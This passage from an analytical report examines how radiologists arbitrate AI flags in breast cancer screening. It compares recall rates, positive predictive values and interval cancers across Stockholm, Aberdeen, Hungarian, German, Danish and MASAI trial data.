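Recalls fell because the meetings dismissed most of the AI's flags. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, a later analysis by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025), breaks down the decisions for 54,991 of the women. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's counts.

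| Who flagged the case | Cases | Recalled | Cancers found | PPV | Cancers per 1,000 flagged cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% | 97 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34% | 283 |

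Arbitrators at the meetings were three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as a woman flagged only by the AI, but they found fewer than half as many cancers among the women flagged by the radiologist. If they had recalled the AI-only cases at the same 14.2% rate, there would have been about 180 more recalls, and one radiologist plus the AI would have recalled about 7% more women than two radiologists, instead of 4% fewer. A service that wants its arbitrators to trust the AI more has to allow for these extra recalls.

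### What the arbitrators in Stockholm knew

When only the AI had flagged a woman's mammogram, the two people in the discussion knew that two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious. Dembrower and colleagues think that this made them more likely to dismiss the flag, and that the trial therefore underestimates how many cancers AI can help to find. In a service that uses AI as the second reader, only one colleague would have judged the mammogram normal.

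But the third opinion could also favor the AI. The AI and the second radiologist flagged some cancers that the first radiologist did not. The trial credits these to the first radiologist and AI together, since the AI's flag alone would have sent them to discussion. However, the people making the decision could also see that the second radiologist had flagged the case. In a service without a second radiologist, they would have seen only the AI's flag.

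The AI and only one of the two radiologists flagged 61 cancers. If the radiologists contributed equally, the first did not flag about 30 of these. The AI's advantage in the main comparison was only 11 cancers, so it would disappear if arbitrators without the second radiologist's opinion dismissed a dozen of the 30. The trial cannot show how many they would have dismissed. Its finding of 4% more cancers therefore depends on arbitrators having more information than they would in a service with one human reader.

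The comparison with two radiologists has a similar weakness. During the discussions, radiologists could see the AI's results for every case, including those that only radiologists had flagged. They may have dismissed some of these cases because the AI score was low, so the recall rate for two radiologists may differ from what it would have been without AI.

### Reviewing what two people have already passed

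In Aberdeen, arbitrators saw the AI's opinion only after routine reading was over. The GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, covered 10,889 women in 2023. Two people read each mammogram, and a third settled any disagreement. If the final decision was not to recall a woman the AI had flagged, two or three senior readers reviewed her mammogram with the AI's outlines on the screen.

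They reviewed 1,345 such cases, 12.4% of all the women. A member of the team timed them with a stopwatch.

| Length of the review | Cases | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 (63%) | 7 (0.8%) | 3 |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 357 (27%) | 19 (5.3%) | 4 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 114 (8%) | 19 (17%) | 2 |
| Over 2 minutes | 16 (1%) | 5 (31%) | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 (1%) | 5 (50%) | 0 |
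| Total | 1,345 | 55 (4.1%) | 11 |

The panel usually had a definite reason for its quick dismissals. In 53.6% of the cases it did not recall, the panel compared the images with earlier mammograms, which the AI had no access to, and found no notable change. In another 30.2%, the marked area had benign features, and in 7.0% the AI had marked calcium in a blood vessel.

The panel was also willing to agree with the AI over colleagues. Four of the 11 women with cancer had already been through ordinary arbitration and not been recalled. Seven of the cancers were invasive, and three of the other four were high-grade. The panel's instructions encouraged recall by including subtle changes that might indicate cancer as well as clearly suspicious findings, but the panel still recalled only about one in 25 women.

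A review lasted about half a minute on average, if each is assigned the midpoint of its time band. Three people would together spend about a minute and a half on a case, less than two ordinary readings take at the study's average of 59 seconds each. Kelly and colleagues had assumed that an arbitration takes as long as five readings. However, the Aberdeen cases may have been quicker to review than those in a service with AI as second reader, because at least two people had already examined each one and found no reason for recall.

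Panel size still has a considerable effect on the number of readings saved. The researchers modelled a design in which the AI replaces the second reader only when it and the first reader both judge a mammogram normal. A panel reviews the AI's remaining flags. The number of readings would fall by 31% with one arbitrator for these extra reviews, 25% with two and 19% with three. Each additional arbitrator adds 1,345 readings, about 6% of the original total. The model counts a 20-second glance as a full reading, so it may understate the time saved with larger panels.

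In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) studied 15,356 women at the six sites of a German screening unit between August 2023 and February 2024. A case went to a meeting of two readers and the programme director if either of two radiologists considered it suspicious or if the AI gave it the highest risk score. Everyone at the meeting could see the AI's results and the earlier mammograms.

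Adding the AI raised cases at the meeting from 1,403 to 2,264, recalls from 689 to 838 and cancers found from 105 to 115. The difference is 861 cases that only the AI had flagged, of which 149 (17%) were recalled and ten were found to be cancer. The PPV of these extra recalls was about 7%, less than half the 15.2% for double reading without AI. In Stockholm, the PPV for AI-only recalls was far higher than for recalls of cases that a radiologist had flagged but the AI had not.

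Nine of the ten cancers were invasive, all of a slow-growing type that responds to hormones. Lehnen and colleagues acknowledge that some might never have caused harm. The AI gave less than its highest score to 13 cancers that radiologists had flagged, including four triple-negative cancers, which tend to be aggressive. Arbitrators would therefore be unwise to treat a lower AI score as proof that a colleague's suspicion is wrong.

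Cancers that only the AI flags are not always harmless. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* shows one from the Stockholm trial, in a 55-year-old woman whom neither radiologist had flagged. The invasive part measured only 9 mm, but the cancer had spread to a lymph node.

### The Hungarian rollout

*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes how MaMMa Klinika, a Hungarian screening provider, introduced AI as an additional reader in stages. The rollout shows how results can change between a pilot and daily use. Ng works for Kheiron, which makes the AI.

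Two radiologists read every mammogram at the provider's four sites, and an arbitrator settled disagreements. The AI then flagged some of the women they had decided not to recall. In the first phase, one senior radiologist at a single site reviewed these flags. The second phase covered all four sites and included the first phase's cases. Three radiologists reviewed each flag, and one of them made the final decision after seeing all three opinions. In live use, from July 2022, a single reviewer decided on each flag. These reviewers were very experienced, reading an average of 25,000 mammograms a year.

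| | First pilot | Extended pilot | Live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 3,746 | 9,112 | 15,953 |
| AI flags reviewed | 396 (10.6%) | 1,024 (11.2%) | 1,186 (7.4%) |
| Recalled | 6 (1.5%) | 22 (2.1%) | 48 (4.0%) |
| Cancers found | 6 | 13 | 11 |
| PPV | 100% | 59% | 23% |

The PPV of 100% in the first pilot is based on only six women. As reviewers recalled a larger share of the flags, the PPV fell steeply, and the number of cancers per 1,000 flags fell from 15 to 13 and then to 9. These falls do not show that the extra recalls were useless, because other things changed too. The provider raised the AI's operating point before live use to reduce the number of reviews, and the sites and reviewers were different. The numbers of cancers were also small throughout.

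Ng and colleagues also calculated what would have happened in live use at a still higher operating point. The AI would have raised 457 flags instead of 1,186. The reviewers had actually recalled 24 of those 457 cases, and ten were cancers. They had also recalled 24 of the other 729, but only one was a cancer. The overall PPV of 23% therefore combines 42% for the stronger flags with 4% for the weaker ones.

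The Aberdeen results were similar. Raising the operating point there would have removed 449 flags, which had led to ten recalls and the detection of one cancer. In each place, the service could have cut these arbitration reviews by at least a third, but it would have missed one cancer.

### Whether arbitrators are too sceptical

Some commentators took the Stockholm analysis as evidence that radiologists distrust AI. The company Lunit attributed the result to a "trust gap" in *Despite strong performance from AI, fewer recalls from AI-flagged cases* (2025), and Murphy concluded in *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* that radiologists are less likely to trust an AI's interpretation than a colleague's. The argument is that arbitrators must be demanding much stronger evidence when the flag comes from AI, since 22% of women recalled after an AI-only flag had cancer, compared with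 only 3.4% of those recalled after one radiologist's flag.

A stricter standard for AI-only flags would produce this result, but the same standard for all flags could too. Suppose that arbitrators recall any woman whose chance of cancer is at least 2.5%, whether AI or a radiologist flagged her. In an invented group of 1,900 women flagged only by AI, 60 have a 30% chance of cancer, 40 have a 2.5% chance, and the rest have a 0.2% chance. The arbitrators recall 100 women and find 19 cancers, a PPV of 19%. In another group of 1,900 women, each flagged by one radiologist, 320 have a 2.5% chance and the rest have a 0.2% chance. The arbitrators recall 320 women and find eight cancers, a PPV of 2.5%.

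The PPVs differ almost eightfold although the standard is the same. Recalling more of the women the AI flagged would achieve little in this example, because the next woman recalled would have a 0.2% chance of cancer, and about 500 women would need tests to find one more cancer.

Suppose instead that 100 of the women whom the AI flagged but the arbitrators did not recall each had a 10% chance of cancer. The arbitrators would be much too strict, missing about ten cancers in this group alone. But the PPV would still be 19%, because it covers only the women who were recalled. Whether arbitrators are too sceptical of the AI depends on the women with the most suspicious mammograms among those not recalled. Those women had no further tests, so nobody knows how many had cancer.

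The results for women flagged by one or both radiologists but not by the AI allow a firmer conclusion, because the PPV is low. The Stockholm meetings recalled 623 of these women and found 18 cancers, or one for every 35 recalls. This group made up almost half of all recalls but only 8% of the cancers. If arbitrators recall the most suspicious cases first, the borderline women they recalled were at most as likely to have cancer as the average for the group.

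The trial therefore provides stronger evidence that arbitrators were lenient towards their colleagues than that they were too harsh on the AI. Whether 35 recalls are too many for one cancer is a matter of judgement, and the German results show that human readers sometimes catch aggressive cancers that an AI misses. But a programme worried about unnecessary recalls could start by reviewing these decisions.

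Comparing programmes gives a rough idea of what more generous arbitration achieves. The table covers only cases that the AI had flagged and that human readers had not selected during routine reading for recall or, in Stockholm and Germany, for discussion.

| | AI-only flags | Recalled | PPV | Cancers found per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, extended pilot | 1,024 | 2.1% | 59% | 13 |
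| Hungary, live use | 1,186 | 4.0% | 23% | 9 |
| Aberdeen | 1,345 | 4.1% | 20% | 8 |
| Stockholm | 1,886 | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| Germany | 861 | 17% | 7% | 12 |

The German meeting recalled about four times the share of flags that the Stockholm meetings did, but found only slightly more cancers per flag. This makes it less likely that arbitrators elsewhere were dismissing many cancers that tests would have revealed. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the programmes used different AI systems and operating points, and the women screened may have differed in how many hidden cancers they had. The German figure is also based on only ten cancers.

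The same comparison shows that PPV is an unreliable measure of trust. Judged by PPV alone, the Stockholm arbitrators would seem too sceptical, the German ones too trusting, and the Aberdeen panel almost perfectly fair, because its PPV was 20% for AI-prompted recalls and 21.9% for routine reading. But the Aberdeen and Stockholm panels recalled nearly the same share of AI-only flags, and they look different mainly because the human recalls used for comparison had such different yields.

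### What later cancers would show

Some cancers that arbitrators dismiss are found later, as interval cancers or at the next screen. Warren and colleagues could identify the 93 overruled cancers at once because the mammograms were years old, but researchers running prospective studies have to wait. At publication, the Hungarian team had two to nine months of follow-up, and the Aberdeen and German teams had no interval-cancer results yet. Dembrower and colleagues planned to follow the Stockholm women for 23 months.

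In Stockholm, arbitrators decided not to recall 1,800 women whom only the AI had flagged and 1,595 whom only one radiologist had flagged. Follow-up would allow a comparison of how many women per 1,000 in each group were later found to have cancer. A clearly higher rate in the AI-flagged group would support the claim that arbitrators had been stricter with the AI. If the rates were similar, the high PPV among recalled women would be a poor reason to ask arbitrators to trust the AI more.

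In London, 3.4% of the women sent home although the AI had flagged their mammograms had an interval or next-round cancer. The same rate in Stockholm would mean about 60 later cancers among the 1,800 women. That would not necessarily mean many mistakes, because some of the cancers, as in London, would probably be away from the AI's mark or too faint to recognise on the original image. To identify the mistakes, specialists would need to compare each tumour's position with the AI's mark and then judge the old image, preferably mixed with images from healthy women so that they did not know who had developed cancer.

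Counting only interval cancers would also miss part of the effect. Slow-growing tumours, like the invasive ones that only the AI flagged in Germany, are more likely to be found at the next screen than to cause symptoms before it. Follow-up therefore has to include the next screening round, although a delay of two or three years in finding a slow-growing cancer may do the woman little harm.

Even complete follow-up gives an average for all dismissed women, most of whom the arbitrators considered plainly normal. The women they nearly recalled matter most here. If a live service used the London pairs' scale, on which 3 or more out of 5 meant recall, it could check how many women with a score of 2 later developed cancer, separately for AI flags and human flags. That would come much closer to showing how many cancers the service would find by recalling slightly more women.

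Follow-up in Stockholm cannot show which combination of readers leads to fewer interval cancers. Every woman there had three readings, and a cancer that one reader caught could no longer become an interval cancer for any combination. That comparison needs separate groups of women, which the Swedish randomised trial of AI triage had. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* reports that the interval-cancer rate in the trial's AI group was 0.88 times the control group's, with an uncertainty range from 0.65 to 1.18.

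## The Swedish randomised trial and programmes that already use AI

MASAI, short for Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence, is the first randomised trial to compare women screened with AI with a similar group screened without it. The women attended four sites in southwest Sweden, and radiologists at a single unit in Malmö read all the images and examined everyone they recalled. A computer assigned each mammogram to one of the two groups after the radiographer took it. Of the first 80,160 women, 127 (0.2%) declined to take part.

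### How the trial used the AI's score

In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, and the second could see the first one's opinion. In the AI group, Transpara, a Dutch system, first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the 2023 report by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the steps that followed. The shares in the table are based on the 39,996 women in the AI group.

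| Risk score | Share of women | Radiologists reading | What they saw from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 76.2% | One | Score |
| 8 or 9 | 15.9% | One | Score and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | 7.2% | Two | Score and marks on suspicious areas |
| No score (software failure) | 0.8% | Two | Nothing |

Readers could see the score from the start, in their list of cases and on the image monitor. They first read each examination without the AI's marks, then looked again with the marks if the score was 8 or more. The researchers turned the marks off for lower scores to avoid distracting readers or causing false alarms. The software also labelled roughly the top 1% of all examinations, a subset of those scoring 10, as extra high risk. Readers had instructions to recall the women in this subset unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

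The AI in MASAI therefore allocated readers and marked findings, but it did not act as a second reader. A score of 10 brought in a second radiologist. If both radiologists judged the mammogram normal, the woman returned to routine screening without anyone having to formally overrule the AI. In a programme with AI as second reader, the same score could have counted as a disagreement with the first reader and sent the case to arbitration.

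The instruction about extra-high-risk cases came closest to counting the AI's assessment as a vote on recall, but radiologists used their discretion freely. They recalled 189 of the 490 women in this group (38.6%) and found cancer in 136 of those recalled.

The software failed on 306 women, a far smaller share than the 8.7% whom the London study had to exclude, partly because the researchers had set up Transpara to analyse mammograms from women with breast implants.

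### Who read the mammograms and who met to discuss them

Sixteen breast radiologists took part. Fourteen had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and one had two years or less. Only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. Twelve read at least 5,000 examinations a year, three read between 1,000 and 3,000, and one read about 700. Before each session, the radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read, so largely the same people read for both groups. They knew which group they were reading, which may have affected how carefully they worked.

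A reader who found a case difficult could refer it to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists looked at the mammogram again and decided together whether to recall the woman. Lång and colleagues do not describe any extra qualification for taking part, or say whether the original reader could be one of the two.

This differs from both of the main NHS rules because a radiologist reading alone could ask for a meeting when unsure, even though no colleague had disagreed. The researchers had worried that AI would lead to more meetings, since readers might want to discuss its marks or feel anxious about working without a second reader.

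The AI group in the MASAI trial had about as many consensus meetings as the control group: 1,584 and 1,576, or 4.0% and 3.9% of women. The Norwegian simulation of triage had predicted a small fall, because single reading removes some disagreements. In MASAI, other referrals must have offset any such fall. Two radiologists read the mammograms of about 3,180 women in the AI group. If radiologists reading alone had never requested a meeting, about half of these women would have had to be referred to one. Radiologists reading alone probably made some of the requests, but the published counts do not list these separately.

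### What the 44% workload reduction includes

The 2023 analysis counted 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the control group, a reduction of 44.3%. These totals include consensus meetings. In the AI group, the single and double readings in the table above add up to 43,177. The remaining 3,168 equal two readings for each of the 1,584 meetings.

Discussing a difficult case may take much longer than reading an ordinary mammogram, so counting each meeting as two readings could underestimate the time it takes. The next table shows the recalculated saving for longer meetings.

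| Total staff time for one meeting, in readings | Saving in total time | Meetings' share of time, control group | Meetings' share of time, AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (as published) | 44% | 4% | 7% |
| 5 | 42% | 9% | 16% |
| 10 | 38% | 16% | 27% |

The last row assumes that each of the two radiologists spends five times as long on a case as on an ordinary reading. Even then, the saving is larger than the 32% that Kelly and colleagues calculated for AI as second reader, assuming arbitration that took less time. The number of meetings hardly changed in MASAI, so no realistic meeting length would eliminate the saving.

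These figures are numbers of readings, not reading times. Lång and colleagues estimated that one radiologist reading 50 examinations an hour would have finished the AI group's work 4.6 months sooner than the control group's. But an examination with AI marks may take longer to read than one without, and the examinations that still had two readers were the most suspicious ones.

### The 2023 safety analysis

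The first analysis was a safety check after 80,033 women had entered the trial. The researchers could have stopped the trial if detection in the AI group had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The AI group's rate was 6.1 per 1,000, compared with 5.1 in the control group. This 20% difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so at that point the trial had shown no fall in detection but had not yet established an increase.

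Radiologists recalled 861 women in the AI group and 817 in the control group. The AI group had 44 more recalls and 41 more detected cancers. In both groups, 1.5% of screened women were recalled but did not have cancer. The positive predictive value of recall was 28.3% with AI and 24.8% without it.

Recalls and cancers were very unevenly spread across the risk scores. The table regroups the published counts for the AI group.

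| Risk score | Women | Recalled | Cancers found | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 259 (0.9%) | 6 | 2% |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 181 (2.8%) | 30 | 17% |
| 10, not extra high risk | 2,385 | 227 (9.5%) | 72 | 32% |
| 10, extra high risk | 490 | 189 (38.6%) | 136 | 72% |
| No score | 306 | 5 (1.6%) | 0 | 0% |

Radiologists recalled 43 women with a score of 7 or less for each cancer they found. In Stockholm, when radiologists but not the AI had flagged a case, the consensus meetings recalled 35 women for each cancer found. The two trials used different AI systems, but in both, recalls that went against a reassuring AI result rarely found cancer. Swedish radiologists also recall women who report a symptom such as a lump if the mammogram does not safely rule out cancer, and symptoms accounted for 114 of the 440 MASAI recalls among women with scores from 1 to 9.

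The researchers expected a low AI score to make radiologists less likely to recall a healthy woman and a high score to make them less likely to miss a cancer. They wanted the AI's opinion to influence radiologists, an effect that other designs try to limit. The 2023 results are compatible with this idea but do not test it. The AI had not analysed the control group's mammograms, so nobody could compare how radiologists treated low-risk women with and without a score.

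Lång told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* (the headline should say "fewer interval cancers"), that her team is now making that comparison by running the same AI on the control group's images. This will show whether radiologists who saw the scores recalled fewer healthy low-risk women and missed fewer cancers in high-risk women than those who did not.

### More cancers found, but similar numbers of interval cancers

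The second analysis, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025), covered everyone in the trial. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports a detection rate of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29%. The groups were nearly equal in size, and radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. According to the position paper, most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

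Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, in January 2026, when every woman had at least two years of follow-up. They included all but 19 of the 105,934 women randomised in the trial.

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
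| Interval cancers larger than 20 mm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive types | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance that the AI group could have at most 20% more interval cancers than the control group. The result met this criterion because the upper end of the uncertainty range was 18% more. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) goes beyond this result by stating that AI reduced breast cancer diagnoses in the following years by 12%. The difference of 11 interval cancers could easily be due to chance. The differences in large and aggressive cancers are encouraging, but they also rest on small numbers, and Gommers and colleagues present them only descriptively.

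The rise in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance. Screening found 338 of 420 cancers in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the control group. These totals include screen-detected and interval cancers but not next-round cancers, so the sensitivity is not comparable with the 49% in London. A fairer comparison is with the 69.9% to 71.7% that Lehnen and colleagues give for German screening between 2011 and 2016.

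With AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared as interval cancers. Two randomised groups of this size should develop about the same number of tumours, so most of the other 65 were probably cancers that would have been found at a later screen or afterwards, or that would never have caused symptoms. If all 65 were harmless and the calculation left them out, sensitivity in the AI group would be 77%, much closer to the control group's 74%. If all 65 were dangerous cancers that the control group had missed, AI's true advantage would be larger than the published one.

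Lång's team plans to study the next screening round, which should help to show whether AI has mainly brought diagnoses forward. If it has, the AI group should have fewer cancers at that round. The team is also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible on the earlier mammograms.

### Denmark's Capital Region

The Capital Region of Denmark, which includes Copenhagen, started using AI triage in ordinary screening on 18 November 2021. Women there aged 50 to 69 are invited every two years. Vejborg (2026), who heads the programme, reports in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* that researchers simulated the use of AI on 114,421 women's screening examinations before the change.

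*Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, 2024) describes the new workflow. Initially, a single radiologist read each examination with an AI score of 5 or less. On 3 May 2022 the region raised this limit to 7. Two radiologists read the rest, aided by marks from the AI. Over the whole period, 66.9% of the women had only one reader, compared with about 92% in MASAI.

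In the Danish programme, 19 senior, full-time breast radiologists read the low-risk mammograms alone. This was a stricter requirement than MASAI's two years of experience, so the Danish results may not apply to a region that gives these mammograms to part-time or newly trained readers.

According to the University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital*, two radiologists who disagree discuss the case or ask a third experienced radiologist to help decide, and the same applies to disagreement with the AI's assessment. A low-risk examination read by only one radiologist can therefore still go to a second person.

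Two examples from the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Detects More Breast Cancers with Fewer False Positives* (2024) show why radiologists must be able to override the AI's score. One woman's mammogram scored 10 because of calcium in an artery. Two radiologists recognised that the calcium was harmless and did not recall her. Another woman's mammogram scored 2, and the AI marked nothing, but the senior radiologist who read it alone saw an area that had changed since the previous screen. The AI had no access to the earlier images. Tests found an invasive cancer 25 mm across.

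Lauritzen and colleagues compared women screened in the 13 months or so before the change with those screened in the 11 months after it.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 60,751 | 58,246 |
| Recall rate | 3.09% | 2.46% |
| Women recalled without cancer | 2.39% | 1.63% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| PPV | 22.6% | 33.6% |
| Invasive cancers up to 1 cm, as a share of those with a recorded size | 36.6% | 44.9% |
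| Median time since previous screen | 845 days | 993 days |

Recalls fell by 20.5%, or about 63 per 10,000 women, and radiologists found about 12 more cancers per 10,000. Ordinary readings fell by 33.5%. This figure starts from two readings for each of the 58,246 women and subtracts one for each of the 38,977 women with a single reader. Unlike MASAI's workload figure, it excludes arbitration, so the true saving would be larger or smaller if the number or length of consensus discussions changed.

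### Why the Danish gains may not all come from AI

Women in the AI period had waited about five months longer since their previous screen (last row of the table), which gave new tumours more time to become visible. This is a serious problem for the comparison. The interval and the detection rate both increased by 18%, so if the number of detectable cancers grows roughly in line with the waiting time, the delay alone could account for most of the increase in detection.

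A longer screening interval should produce larger tumours, but a bigger share of the invasive cancers measured 1 cm or less. This suggests that the AI, or the way radiologists worked with it, helped to find some cancers earlier. The longer interval also does not obviously explain the fall in recalls. Other changes could have contributed, such as different staff or a different mix of women attending for the first time.

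Another limitation is the short follow-up. Lauritzen and colleagues allowed at least 180 days, enough to learn the results of most recalls but not to count the cancers that radiologists missed. Lee and Friedewald warn in an editorial, summarised in RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*, that the higher detection rate may not mean fewer interval cancers. They also note that clinics used older computer-aided detection for many years before a large study found that it had not improved accuracy.

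If AI did cause the fall in recalls, it could have done so in several ways. Fewer women had two readers, so fewer had two chances of being flagged. Radiologists may have felt reassured by low scores. The AI's marks may have helped pairs of readers agree that a finding was harmless. Arbitrators may have dismissed more cases. Comparing a single recall rate before and after the change does not separate these effects.

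### The German consensus conference

PRAIM, a much larger study of AI in routine screening, covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how 119 radiologists used a system called Vara MG. At least one author works for the company that makes Vara MG.

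Two radiologists in the German programme read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, the case goes to a consensus conference, so Germany follows the all-recall rule. Both original readers and a head radiologist attend, and other radiologists from the site may join. If the suspicion remains after the discussion, the woman comes back for tests. This is very different from arbitration by an English third reader who decides alone, because the radiologist who raised the concern can defend it in discussion with the colleague who may have judged the mammogram normal.

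In PRAIM, the AI assisted both readers instead of replacing one. It tagged as normal the examinations it rated very unlikely to show cancer, about 57% of the total. It also selected the most suspicious 1.5% for what the developers call a safety net. A radiologist first read these examinations without seeing any alert. If the radiologist judged one normal, the software displayed a warning and marked the suspicious area. The radiologist could then accept the warning or keep the original opinion.

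A warning therefore reached the conference only if a radiologist accepted it. Radiologists saw warnings for 2,233 women and accepted 1,077 of them (48%). The accepted warnings led to 541 recalls and 204 detected cancers, or 91 cancers for every 1,000 warnings shown. In Stockholm, the AI-only flags had yielded 10 cancers per 1,000. German radiologists had good reason to take the warnings more seriously, because the AI rarely issued them.

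Eisemann and colleagues describe the 204 as cancers that radiologists would otherwise have missed, which may be too strong. These are cases in which a radiologist changed an opinion after a warning, but each woman also had another reader, who might have flagged some of the same cancers. The outcomes of the 1,156 women whose warnings the radiologists rejected are also not yet known. The researchers plan to examine these cases after two to three years of follow-up.

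### What German radiologists discussed

The conferences considered 54,337 women whom at least one reader had flagged, 11.8% of everyone screened. They recalled 19,330 of these women and decided against recalling the rest, almost two-thirds. The recalls led to 2,881 cancer diagnoses.

About a quarter of the conference cases had a normal tag from the AI.

| Mammograms tagged normal | AI group | Control group |
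|---|---|---|
| Total | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Discussed at a conference | 8,032 (5.2%) | 5,454 (5.1%) |
| Recalled | 1,905 | 1,162 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |

Radiologists in the control group read with their usual software and did not see the tags. If the tags had made readers much less suspicious, a smaller share of these women should have reached a conference in the AI group than in the control group. The shares were almost the same. This is only weak evidence that the tags had no such effect, because different radiologists contributed different numbers of cases to the two groups.

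Across both groups, conferences discussed 13,486 mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal and found 45 cancers, or one for every 300 discussions. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would happen if nobody read the tagged mammograms or sent them to a conference. The conference rate would have been 19% lower than without AI and the recall rate 15% lower, while detection would still have been about 17% higher. Screening would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found among the tagged mammograms in the AI group. The scenario shows how much of the conferences' work concerned women at very low risk, but no programme in the study had tried leaving the tagged mammograms unread.

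### How the conference distorted the comparison

PRAIM did not assign women to groups at random. A woman belonged to the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists used the AI-supported software for the final report. Radiologists chose whether to use it for each case, and they could already see in their list which cases were tagged as normal.

Some radiologists used the AI software to read the examinations tagged normal and then switched to their usual software for the rest, so the more suspicious examinations tended to end up in the control group. They switched partly because readers mark worrying areas on the images to show colleagues at the consensus conference, which could easily display these marks together only if everyone had used the same program. The AI software also lacked a useful zoom function at first.

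The researchers corrected for this by giving most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to fall into either group, based on who read them and whether the AI had tagged them normal.

| | AI group, unadjusted | Control group, unadjusted | AI group, adjusted | Control group, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recall rate | 4.45% | 3.84% | 3.74% | 3.83% |
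| PPV | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |
| Conference rate | 12.4% | 10.9% | 11.3% | 11.1% |

The adjustment turns a higher recall rate with AI into a slightly lower one and reverses the difference in PPV. It may well be right, since Eisemann and colleagues got similar results with several statistical methods. But the adjusted results still depend on the statistical model being sound, and a randomised trial would not need such a correction.

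After adjustment, the conference rate was almost the same with and without AI, as in MASAI. In both studies, a person filtered the AI's output before a case could go to conference. This probably explains why arbitration did not increase as it did in London, where nobody filtered the AI's flags first.

PRAIM did not reduce the number of people who read each mammogram, so it did not directly measure saved work. Radiologists in the AI group spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others. Examinations in the safety net took a median of 99 seconds, because considering a warning takes time even if the radiologist rejects it.

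### More in situ cancers

In all three programmes, much of the increase in detection came from in situ cancers, in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the duct where they began. Some would become invasive without treatment, but others would never cause harm. The table shows how many more cancers radiologists found with AI than without it.

| | Additional invasive cancers per 1,000 women | Additional in situ cancers per 1,000 women |
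|---|---|---|
| MASAI, 2023 analysis | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Danish Capital Region | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| PRAIM, adjusted | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The Danish column for in situ cancers includes every cancer that was not invasive. In PRAIM, chance could explain the increase in invasive cancers but not the increase in in situ cancers. MASAI's results look better when all its women are included, because most of the additional cancers are then invasive.

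These figures matter for arbitration because in situ cancers often appear as calcifications. Lång and colleagues, like the London readers, suspect that AI may still be oversensitive to calcifications. Arbitrators who dismiss them may spare some women unnecessary treatment but delay treatment that others need, and a higher detection rate does not show how these benefits and harms balance.

### Routine use in Sweden

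Lång says in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* (2026) that many Swedish regions have started to introduce AI-supported screening and that more are likely to follow. She considers it fairly easy to start, since a region mainly has to connect the software to its existing computer systems. Region Skåne, where the trial took place, had its own health technology assessment, HTA syd's *Artificiell intelligens vid bröstcancerscreening med mammografi* (2024). Lång was a member of the assessment's expert group, so it was not fully independent of the trial.

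Her statement does not distinguish regions that use AI for triage from any that have let it replace a reader. The difference matters because MASAI supports only triage. Gommers told ecancer that the results do not justify replacing health professionals, because at least one radiologist still has to read each mammogram. The Stockholm trial is more relevant to using AI as a second reader, though every woman in it still had two human readers.

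*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a recent review, blurs this distinction. It concludes that the evidence supports AI as a second reader in programmes that test it locally, but also notes that only one randomised trial, in one country and with one AI system, has shown an increase in detection. In that trial, MASAI, the AI was not a second reader. The UK's EDITH trial will randomise women to screening with AI as a second reader.

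### Why neither kind of study isolates arbitration

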